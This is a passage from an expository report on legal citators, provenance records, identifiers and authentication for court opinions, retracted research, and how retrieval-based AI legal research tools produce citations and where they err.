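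Many of the disagreements may concern labels that would not stop a careful lawyer from citing the case. Researchers who later reused Hellyer's data, in a test described below, kept 239 of the relationships. Of these, 132 could properly be labeled "distinguished by", which often means only that the facts differed, and 30 involved an overruling, a reversal or a similar loss of authority. Only 10 were neutral citations that a service had wrongly marked as negative, so false alarms explain little of the disagreement.

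The sample also contains only relationships that at least one service had marked as negative, so it leaves out any that all three missed, and the failure rates are too low to that extent. Most cases have few or no negative citations, so the rates don't measure how often the signal on an ordinary case is wrong. The decisions came from one court in one month and had accumulated more than thirty years of citations. One person judged the treatments, although he set aside those on which reasonable experts could differ. He also showed his results to the three companies before publication and answered some of their criticisms in the article.

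Hellyer answers anyone who doubts his judgement by pointing only to the disagreement between the services. If their differences can't be settled objectively, the labels are matters of opinion, yet no service marked any of the 357 as open to interpretation. This argument holds even if some of his own readings are wrong.

### Other tests of the commercial services

Kirschenfeld's smaller study also found disagreement between Shepard's and KeyCite. He took 116 cases with yellow KeyCite flags and compared the most negative later opinion that each service listed. The services listed the same opinion in 31 cases. In 17 of those, their descriptions clearly differed, and he judged 11 of the Shepard's descriptions and 9 of KeyCite's to be accurate. These 17 cases are hard ones because they were selected for disagreement, and he had to write the KeyCite definitions himself, so the scores are weak evidence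 of which service is better.

In one of the 17, Shepard's recorded that a later opinion had overruled *Reed v. Reed* in part, and gave the case a red hexagon. KeyCite described the same opinion as declining to follow *Reed* and showed no flag. Kirschenfeld judged the Shepard's description to be the accurate one.

The newest comparisons come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Filevine's product manager searched Westlaw and Lexis for negative treatment of *Freedom Mortgage v. Engel* in reported opinions. He found 28 opinions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41%. That percentage fits 12 shared opinions out of 29 in total, so a Lexis subscriber would miss 16 and a Westlaw subscriber one, though he presented the test as evidence that subscribers to either service miss opinions. The test covered a single case, and he didn't report whether the negative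 labels found on only one service were correct.

LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026) is a vendor's study of its own product. In June 2026 the company searched Westlaw for "admissibility of evidence" in decisions from 2004 to 2024 and compared the signals on the first 1,000 cases that appeared in both services.

| Signal | Shepard's | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.6% | 2.4% |
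| Orange | 0.8% | Not used |
| Yellow | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| Green (positive treatment) | 24.5% | Not used |
| Blue (analysis available) | 47.6% | Not used |
| None | 1.3% | 77.3% |

The last row mostly reflects a difference in design, because KeyCite has no colour for positive or neutral discussion, though LexisNexis presents it as the striking result. The study counted signals without checking them against the opinions. The two services marked nearly the same number of cases red, 26 and 24, but LexisNexis doesn't report how many were red on both.

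Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the commercial citators on Hellyer's scale since 2018. The Free Law Project is preparing a set of expert-labelled citations that would make one easier, although it intends the set for grading AI citators. Gao (2025), in *Citator Expert Annotation Project*, reports that by September 2025, 30 volunteers, including law librarians, practising lawyers and court clerks, had worked through more than 7,600 citations in over 180 Supreme Court cases. Close to 4,000 of those citations had final labels. Two people read each case and a third settles disagreements. If the experts still can't agree, they record the treatment as "Ambiguous", a label Hellyer did not find in any of the commercial services.

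### Can language models label the treatment?

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, used Hellyer's annotations as an answer key. They removed the relationships he had marked as ambiguous, which left 329, and found the later opinion on CourtListener for 239 of those. They then had four models label each treatment, first with five broad labels and then with the about 16 finer labels that citators use. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any label Hellyer had accepted.

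Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the broad labels, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest on the fine labels, at 67.7%. These scores are less impressive when compared with a program that always gives the same answer. Always answering "limited or distinguished", the most common broad label, would score 65%, because that label was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships. Always answering "distinguished by" would score 55% on the fine labels.

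The models did worst on rare labels, some of which matter most. GPT-5-mini never correctly predicted "reversed by", "questioned by" or "abrogation recognized by". Demir and Canbaz report seven fine labels with no correct predictions, but their detailed results list six, one of which had no test examples. GPT-5-mini found 13 of the 18 opinions that acknowledged an earlier overruling, but only 2 of the 6 labelled as overruling a case themselves. With so few examples, one or two different answers would change these rates considerably.

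Since confusing "criticized by" with "questioned by" does less harm than overlooking an overruling, Demir and Canbaz also measured how far off each answer was. They placed the broad labels on a scale:

- 1: neutral citation
- 2: conflict noted
- 3: limited or distinguished
- 4: criticized or questioned
- 5: invalidated

The error is the distance between the model's answer and the right one, averaged over all relationships. Calling an invalidated case "criticized or questioned" counts as 1, and calling it neutral counts as 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error on the broad labels, 0.39.

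About four in five answers were exactly right and added nothing to the average error of 0.39 steps. The wrong answers were off by an average of nearly two steps, roughly the distance between "invalidated" and "limited or distinguished". The measure also ignores the direction of an error. Labelling a sound case as invalidated wastes a lawyer's time, whereas labelling an invalidated case as neutral can lose a client's case, yet each counts as an error of 4.

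One of the errors is the same kind of mistake KeyCite made with *Brandenburger*. A court rejected a claimant's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model wrongly treated this as narrowing *Kail* itself.

The model's 79.1% isn't directly comparable to the 67% that Hellyer found for Shepard's, because the tasks were different. Shepard's had to find the later opinions, and omissions counted against it. Demir and Canbaz write in their method description that the models received only the paragraphs that discussed the cited case, although their discussion of limitations describes full opinions. The models also weren't tested on the ambiguous relationships. These were 2025 models, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

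Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of 236 Supreme Court decisions that expressly overruled earlier ones, so the models had to find the relevant passage themselves. The median length was more than 17,000 words. When asked which case or cases a decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fully right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 but 35% on those before 1882. When asked directly whether the decision had overruled a named case, GPT-5 wrongly said no 55 times and was unsure 3 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, which is less dangerous than a wrong "no" but means a lawyer still has to read the decision.

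A citator also has to avoid raising too many false alarms. The Free Law Project's early test covered about 1,000 records, 149 of them overrulings. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than 90% of the overrulings, and at least a fifth of its alarms were false. Overrulings are much rarer in ordinary case law, so a larger share of alarms would be false there. If 15% of records are overrulings, a model that finds 90% of them and is right in 80% of its alarms wrongly flags about 4% of the other records. If only 1% of records were overrulings, the same rates would produce 9 correct alarms and about 40 false ones per 1,000 records, so somebody would still have to read the flagged opinions.

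Newer evidence is more favourable but thinner. In 2026 Swidey, who works at Third Wave Systems, had models from two families check each other's reading of later opinions. The first stage caught 62 of 64 Supreme Court cases known to have been overruled, and the full process confirmed or flagged all of them. Overruled Supreme Court cases are among the easiest to catch because other documents discuss them by name. The published summary also gives no false alarm rate.

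Swidey also used the process to check citations in models' answers to legal questions. Of 441 citations to real cases, 30 (6.8%) were to cases that a court had overruled, vacated or otherwise treated negatively. Checking only that each case exists would not have caught these 30.

### What a signal certifies

A red signal means that a publisher has recorded a later decision as taking away a case's authority on at least one point. The lawyer should then read that decision to see which point the court rejected and whether the court's rulings bind the judge in the current case. A guide from Vanderbilt University suggests reading newer decisions before older ones and those of higher courts in one's own jurisdiction before those of lower courts, and giving priority to an overruling that applies to the issue at hand.

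A reader can conclude much less from the absence of a warning. Perhaps no court has doubted the case, but the publisher may also have missed or misread a later opinion, or no one may have cited the case for decades. Two decisions may also contradict each other without either citing the other, and a citator built only from citations cannot record that conflict. It would also have no label for the years in which the Supreme Court stopped applying *Chevron*. Filevine's search for similar reasoning is meant to find conflicts between cases that don't cite each other, but no independent test shows how many it finds.

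Kirschenfeld concludes that a citation index can't establish on its own that a case is bad law, and certainly not that it is good law. He then asks what a warning is worth if it only tells lawyers to read a case they should have read anyway. They would have read the cited case, but the warning also leads them to the later one, which they may not know exists. In the *Archer* example, the lawyer with the taped notice needs the citator to find the 2012 decision. After reading it, the lawyer can cite *Archer* for delivery and tell the judge that the court has overruled it on the notice period.

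## What does provenance tracking record, and what can it not show?

Provenance tracking records how a text got from the body that issued it to the reader, whereas a citator records how later courts treat a decision. For a court opinion, a good provenance record lists the court, the version, anyone who altered the text, and the date someone fetched the copy. Software can log most of this without any legal judgement.

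### One quotation and its record

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets technical standards for the web. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a general format for provenance records. The format has three basic elements. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a paragraph. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities, as when a program converts a file. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The format also names the links between these elements, such as one entity deriving from another or one agent acting on behalf of another.

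Suppose the 2019 opinion in the invented *Archer* example contains the words "a notice sent by text message counts as delivered", and a lawyer quotes them in a 2026 brief. The record would have four rows.

| Entity | Derived from | Activity | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's file | Nothing earlier on record | Court issues the opinion, March 4, 2019 | State supreme court |
| Database text | Court's file | Publisher converts the file, March 4, 2019 | Publisher and its conversion software |
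| Retrieved passage | Database text | Search tool fetches a passage, June 10, 2026 | Search software, acting for the lawyer |
| Quotation in the brief | Retrieved passage | Lawyer drafts the brief, June 11, 2026 | Lawyer, acting for the client |

W3C treats a quotation as a special kind of derivation, so its notation for the last row is

`wasDerivedFrom(quotation, passage, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])`

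The record is most useful when something goes wrong. If the quotation doesn't match the court's file, a checker can compare the entities row by row and find the step that changed the words. If that step was the conversion, the publisher can look for every other opinion that the same version of the software processed. Thomson Reuters faced this task in 2016, after its software dropped words near page breaks. In a similar example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart uses the record to find who made the chart and from which government dataset.

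Provenance tracking treats each version of a text as a separate entity. If the court had corrected its opinion on March 20, 2019, the record would list two court files and mark the second as a revision of the first. Without this version history, a judge who finds that the lawyer's quotation differs from the current opinion can't tell whether the lawyer misquoted it or the court changed it.

The record can also be wrong, so W3C allows a set of provenance statements to have its own provenance, which shows who made the statements and when. In the example, the court would vouch for the first row, the publisher for the second, the search company for the third and the lawyer for the last.

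### Identifiers for court opinions

A record also has to identify the opinion, and American opinions can have several identifiers.

| Identifier | Example | Who assigns it | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docket number | No. 3:23-cv-39 | Court | A lawsuit and everything filed in it |
| Reporter citation | 972 N.E.2d 807 | Usually a commercial publisher | The volume and page where an opinion begins |
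| Database number | 2024 U.S. Dist. LEXIS 18001 | Commercial publisher | A document in one company's database |
| Neutral citation | 2024 N.H. 1 | Court | One opinion, whoever publishes it |

A docket number is ambiguous without the name of the court, because different courts use the same numbers. Even with the court's name, it may not identify a single ruling, because one lawsuit can produce many. A database number identifies a single document, but may be of little use to someone who subscribes to a different service.

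Neutral citations avoid both problems. Free Law Project's *The Case for Neutral Citations in the Law* explains that the court numbers each year's decisions and the paragraphs within them, so a pinpoint citation doesn't depend on a printed page. A lawyer can cite one passage of the Illinois decision *Progressive Direct v. Jungkans* either as paragraph 25 or as page 814 of the printed reporter. The paragraph number is more precise and is available the day the court issues the decision, whereas the printed volume may take months.

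American courts have been slow to adopt neutral citations. Louisiana's Supreme Court started using them in 1994, and *understanding public domain case citations* (2025) counted seventeen states that use them for at least some cases. According to Martin (2025), in *Open and Timely Public Access to Final, Citable U.S. Case Law*, at least 27 state high courts still treat Thomson Reuters' printed volumes as the official version of their decisions. So do nearly all federal courts below the Supreme Court. North Carolina's Supreme Court began issuing neutral citations in 2021 and stopped in January 2023, reportedly because numbering paragraphs was too much work.

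Some courts that issue neutral citations still treat a later printed version as final and warn that it may contain revisions. A lawyer who copies a sentence from such a court's website may therefore be quoting text that isn't final.

### The dispute over page numbers

West long claimed that competitors couldn't copy its page numbers. In 1986 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed and ruled against LEXIS, which had planned to mark West's page breaks in its online opinions. Five years later, in *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, the Supreme Court held that copyright in a collection of facts protects an original selection or arrangement, not the labour of compiling it.

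Matthew Bender and HyperLaw, which sold court opinions on CD-ROM, asked a court to declare that they could include West's page numbers in the opinions. The Second Circuit ruled for the companies in *Matthew Bender & Company, Inc. v. West Publishing Co* (1998). West conceded that a computer program set its page breaks automatically, so the court found nothing creative in them.

West also argued that the page numbers would let a user rebuild its copyrighted arrangement of cases. Judge Jacobs replied that West already let competitors print the first page number of each case, which revealed the same arrangement. A user who wanted a copy would also have to retrieve and print the cases one at a time. Judge Sweet, dissenting, regarded the page numbers as a product of West's whole editorial system and thought the ruling gave competitors the commercial value of that system.

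The ruling doesn't bind courts in the Eighth Circuit. Even where it lets competitors copy the numbers, they still have to get them. Martin reports that LEXIS licenses the data from Thomson Reuters, while other companies can buy the books and extract it at considerable cost. Much of the system for citing American case law therefore still depends on one company.

### Authenticating official texts

An identifier leads a reader to a document but doesn't show whether anyone has altered the copy. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, addressed this problem in 2011 with the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act. A state that adopts the Act must preserve its official electronic texts, keep them permanently available to the public, and provide a way to check that they are unaltered. Courts then presume that an authenticated text is an accurate copy.

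The Act lets each state choose the technology. *UELMA Enactments*, a table by the American Association of Law Libraries, lists California's set-up cost as $135,000 to $165,000, with $40,000 to $70,000 a year after that. In California and Arizona the Act covers the constitution, the codes and the session laws (the statutes as the legislature passed them), but not court opinions, so it wouldn't help the lawyer with the quotation about text messages.

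A digital signature is one way to authenticate a file. The publisher's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file and signs it with a secret key. A reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If even one character has changed since the signing, the check fails. But if conversion software dropped a word before the publisher signed the file, the check still succeeds on the faulty text.

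Timestamps have a similar limit. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, planned each step of a study in writing beforehand and recorded a hash of each plan in the Bitcoin blockchain, which proves that the plan existed by a certain time. For three steps, the timestamp is 5 to 22 minutes later than the first results, so the only evidence that those plans came first is Gracia's own public logs.

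Writers can archive ordinary web pages with a service such as Perma.cc, which Harvard's law library runs. It saves a copy of the page and gives the copy a permanent link, so readers can see what the writer saw even if the page later changes. The saved copy doesn't show whether the page's claims are true.

Gracia's study also shows how an authentic text can mislead. The European Union corrects errors in its legislation by publishing a separate notice, called a corrigendum, and leaves the original publication unchanged. The French version of a 2002 directive on working time in road transport originally required employers to keep records for at least one year, but the corrected period is two years. Someone who accurately quotes the original official text will therefore give the wrong period.

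Gracia was able to check 2,082 corrections against a public collection of EU law that developers use to train models. In 1,989 cases (95.5%), the collection still had the erroneous wording. Gracia also showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages to test whether they could tell which wording applies. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. When a label gave each version's date and said which one came from a corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. The labels made the question easy, but a provenance record holds this kind of information.

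### Retracted papers

Scientific publishing has a public record of withdrawn sources. Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), which leads to the article even if the publisher moves it. Crossref, a nonprofit that registers DOIs, stores data about each article and distributes a database of retractions compiled by Retraction Watch, a news site. Software can check a DOI against that database. Tracking overruled court decisions is harder, because an editor often has to interpret what a court did, whereas a retraction is a dated announcement about a named paper.

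Researchers still miss retractions. *RetraLytix* (2026), which describes a dashboard for retraction data, notes that these data are often scattered across publishers' websites. Gracia took a random sample of papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Other works cited 212 of these (53%) a year or more after the retraction, although OpenAlex marks nearly all of them as retracted.

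A retraction doesn't prove that a paper's findings are false. Gracia found that the retraction notices for about 12,650 papers mentioned errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. A plagiarised result may be correct, and many wrong papers are never retracted.

### Models that cite retracted papers

Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model trained on such a collection learns the findings without learning that they were retracted.

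Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns. Because that prompt asked about quality, Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access directly about retraction. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers, the models identified 12% to 18% as retracted. They often gave the reason that the text provided didn't mention a retraction.

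Chatbots did better, but not reliably, in a test that Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. The researchers took 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and gave no warning in more than a third of those. Naming the retracted paper was usually correct, so the fault was the missing warning. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but this doesn't show caution, because it invented references in 82 answers.

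Research tools did no better than general chatbots. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for eight papers, while SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for research, did so for none. The scoring was strict, since calling a paper "controversial" counted as wrong. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some research tools rely on databases that rarely receive updates from services such as Crossref. The tests ran from June to September 2025, so the results don't show how current models perform.

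Models also mistake valid papers for retracted ones. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on 132 references, many by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of his retracted papers and wrongly called almost 18% of his valid ones retracted. They made the same mistake with about 4.5% of valid papers by other authors named J. Boldt, so they may have been judging papers partly by the author's reputation. Thelwall's models, which didn't see authors' names, made this mistake in only about 0.1% of their answers on valid papers.

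*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for systems that write research papers:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

The score needs only public retraction data and a judgement of how each citation is used. A system with one retracted paper among 500 supporting citations would score 0.998. According to the paper, most systems would score about this well on broad topics because retractions are rare, and the score is informative mainly on topics with many fraudulent papers.

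### Where the record stops

Suppose the full sentence in the 2019 opinion is "The landlord argues that a notice sent by text message counts as delivered", and the court then rejects the argument. The search tool returned only the words after "argues that". All four rows of the record are still accurate, and every quoted word is in the court's file, but the brief presents a rejected argument as the court's rule. In the notation of Taranukhin and Shwartz, the record helps to establish the authority a, and perhaps the date in the context k, but it can't show that a supports the claim c. If the record also gave the passage's position in the opinion, a checker could quickly find the missing words, but someone would still have to read them.

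A provenance record can also be accurate when the text it traces is made up. W3C's definition of an entity includes imaginary things, and a correct record of the *Varghese* text that entered Westlaw and LexisNexis would lead back through the judge's appendix and the lawyers' filing to ChatGPT. This record would have been useful because it would have shown that the text didn't start with a court.

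When a model writes a sentence without searching, a record can name the model, its version, the prompt and the time, but not the sentence's source. Even a complete list of the training data wouldn't identify it, because W3C's definition of derivation requires that one document influenced another, not just that a process used the first and produced the second. Someone with access to the training data could search for long passages that the model copied word for word, but most answers contain none.

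Gracia looked for this influence by comparing a model trained on legal texts, including the uncorrected EU laws, with the general model it was built from. If the uncorrected laws had shaped the legal model, it should have favoured the erroneous wording more often than the general model. It favoured that wording in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model, so the test didn't connect the errors to the training texts.

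Asking the model for its source doesn't solve the problem, because the model generates that answer the same way it generated the claim. In Thelwall's test, one model labeled a valid paper as retracted and made up a retraction notice. The notice included a journal name, an accusation of copying from three earlier papers, and a DOI ending in "xxxx".

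## How does a model with retrieval produce a cited answer, and where does it go wrong?

A language model that searches before it answers can point to a text it received, which a model writing from memory can't do. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools, describes the two settings as open-book and closed-book. Asked when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a system with retrieval can copy the year from a database record, while a model working from memory gives a likely year.

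Most legal questions are harder. Suppose a tenant in the state where the invented case *Archer v. Bell* was decided asks a research tool, "How much notice does my landlord have to give, and does a note taped to my door count?" The correct answer is that the landlord must give 30 days' notice, under the 2012 decision that partly overruled *Archer*, and that a taped note counts, under the part of *Archer* that the court followed in 2019. A typical system takes six steps to answer, and each can introduce an error.

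### Finding the passages

The system first rewrites the question as search queries, because court opinions rarely describe a notice as a note taped to a door. It might search for "minimum notice period" and "service of notice by posting". If the rewrite drops an important fact, such as the tenant's state, the search may return rules that don't apply. The rewrite can also mistake the legal issue. Magesh and colleagues gave a bar exam question to Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches the company's guides for lawyers. The question was whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash, which depends on negligence law. The tool retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, so it failed on applicability before the model began writing its answer.

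The system then searches by keyword, by vector or by both. A keyword search scores each passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It works well for case names, section numbers and set phrases, but it can miss an opinion that describes "affixing" a notice to "the premises" if the query uses different words. The missed opinion may be the one that changed the rule, so this error affects whether the answer is current as well as whether it is supported.

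A vector search compares meanings, at least approximately. A separate model converts the query and every passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The system then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's list of numbers and d is the passage's. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |q| and |d| are the lists' geometric lengths. If each list had only two numbers, a query of (3, 4) and a passage of (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same query and a passage of (4, −3) would score 0.

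A high score means that two texts are similar, but one may not answer the other. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research chatbot, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the answer relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. They also asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by another judge in which the plaintiff was named Luther. This citation would pass a check that the case exists, but the case doesn't support the answer. A system without a minimum score returns the closest passage even when the collection holds no suitable authority, a problem that *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) examines.

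In the third step, ranking, the system merges its results and keeps the best few. *Archer* discusses both halves of the tenant's question, while the 2012 decision discusses only the notice period. A ranking by similarity would probably put *Archer* first even though it is partly overruled, and the tenant might read that the notice period is 60 days. Software can use editors' work to avoid this. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, for example, draws on headnotes, Key Numbers and KeyCite markers as well as opinions. But a rule that demoted every case with a red flag would also push down *Archer* on taped notices, where it is still good law.

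### Writing the answer

The system then copies the best passages into the model's prompt, usually as excerpts. An excerpt can lose the words that give it meaning, as when "The landlord argues that" is cut from the front of an argument the court rejected. It can also lose the page numbers needed for a pinpoint citation. These errors affect quotation, support and weight, and they are hard to trace from outside the system. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about tax court deadlines. The tool listed the documents it had retrieved but not the excerpts the model received, so Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the excerpt lacked the key information or the model failed to use it.

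In the fifth step the model writes the answer, and nothing forces it to follow the passages. One AI-Assisted Research answer stated that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full rights in the digital goods they made in the game Second Life. The cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Another answer stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. A third stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. All three are errors of support, and the third is also an error of weight, because the model got the ranking of the courts wrong.

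Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may also follow a general rule that appeared thousands of times in its training data, even when the search returns a passage with the correct exception. This could happen with the veteran's appeal deadline, since far more texts probably state the 30-day rule than the 60-day one.

Finally, the system attaches citations. Some models write a passage number after each sentence as they go. In other systems, separate software matches finished sentences to passages. Either method can attach one citation to a sentence that makes two claims. If the tool's answer to the tenant is "the landlord must give 30 days' notice and a taped note counts" and it cites *Archer*, the source supports the second claim and contradicts the first.

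A citator signal doesn't necessarily reveal a bad citation either. After *Dobbs* overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, Lexis+ AI still gave the *Casey* test as current law, citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a decision that described *Casey*. Shepard's showed a positive symbol beside *Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. The symbol was correct for *Reynolds*, but the answer depended on *Casey*.

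### Compared with writing from memory

When software builds a citation from a database record, the case should exist and its name should match its number. A model writing from memory is most likely to fail these two checks, and they are the only ones Liu and colleagues measured in their experiment with eight default ChatGPT models. The error rate fell to 1.23% and later rose to 6.57%. They reconstructed the prompts from real filings with invented citations, such as an objection to a judge's refusal to waive court fees.

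The description of the experiment mentions no search tool, so these rates most likely apply to writing from memory. The newer models also cited less famous cases, which are harder to verify. The median case cited by the GPT-3.5 models had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model.

A model with retrieval can still invent citations. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases decided in 2025. But most of the errors they found were in the other checks.

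### How Lexis and Westlaw did in 2024

Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools, publishing their questions and plan before collecting the answers. They took 40 questions word for word from a legal benchmark and a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted another 162. Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. The products have since changed, so the results describe earlier versions.

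The graders first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the sources of the correct ones. A grounded answer cites valid sources for its key claims, an ungrounded one cites none, and a misgrounded one cites a source that doesn't support the claim or doesn't apply. For example, an answer is misgrounded if it correctly says that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the first labels, graded 48 of the answers again and agreed with those labels 85.4% of the time.

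| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no search tool. Ask Practical Law AI's low hallucination rate is mostly due to its many incomplete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of the answers from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with roughly 45% for each of the Thomson Reuters tools. Magesh and colleagues note that Westlaw's longer answers also contained more statements that could be wrong. If errors were spread evenly over words, Lexis's rate of 17% in 219 words would become about 26% in Westlaw's 350 words, so length could account for roughly half of the gap between them.

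The tools also went wrong at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found useful passages that the model then misread, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. The researchers inferred these causes by comparing each answer with the list of retrieved documents, and an answer could have more than one cause.

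Both companies objected. Thomson Reuters replied in *AI on Trial* that the researchers had used the wrong tool. The first version of the study had tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, because the company had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw product. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the company then provided the Westlaw product, which hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

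Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, responded to the second version for the company. He wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements, and that the study included kinds of questions customers rarely ask. His post doesn't define accuracy or list the questions, so outsiders can't compare the two figures. In a later post, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024), he argued for calling these failures "errors", because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

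LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination" (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). The company repeated its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" and explained that a citation without a link is one it couldn't validate. It also publicised the Stanford study's favourable comparison of Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. A working link shows only that the document exists, so a tool could keep the promise about links by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, as Magesh and colleagues observe.

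The objection about unusual questions is partly right, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and acknowledge that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers meet errors in daily use. But they were testing advertised claims that retrieval avoided or eliminated hallucinations, and hard questions are a fair test of such claims.

### Newer tests

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) evaluates eight systems built by researchers, not commercial products. Each system combined one of two search methods, keyword search (BM25) or vector search (E5), with one of four models. The systems answered 149 English questions about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one claim that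 the evidence didn't support.

| Model | GDPR, keyword | GDPR, vector | Civil code, keyword | Civil code, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |

Each search method did better in four of the eight comparisons, so neither is safer in general. Most faulty answers contained a single unsupported claim. GPT-5 with keyword search averaged 17.9 claims per GDPR answer, and 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, yet one answer in five contained at least one unsupported claim. A lawyer who checks a few claims in such an answer will probably miss the unsupported one.

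Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, this rate is 16.6%, double the overall rate of 8.3%. Contradicted claims should be a subset of unsupported ones, so the strict figures are hard to interpret.

An outside legal expert then wrote 142 new questions for six of the systems. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held. The Llama systems remained the weakest, but the ranking at the top changed. On the civil code, GPT-5 with keyword search rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, and GPT-4 with vector search became the best system, at 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. False premises were part of the difficulty. GPT-5 with keyword search made no unsupported claims on the 13 false-premise questions in the first set, but it made them on about 31% of the expert's false-premise questions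 about the GDPR.

These rates aren't comparable with those from 2024. The systems searched one law at a time, so they never had to choose between courts or detect that a later case had overruled an earlier one. The models are also older than the best available now, and Das and colleagues leave expert review of the labels to future work.

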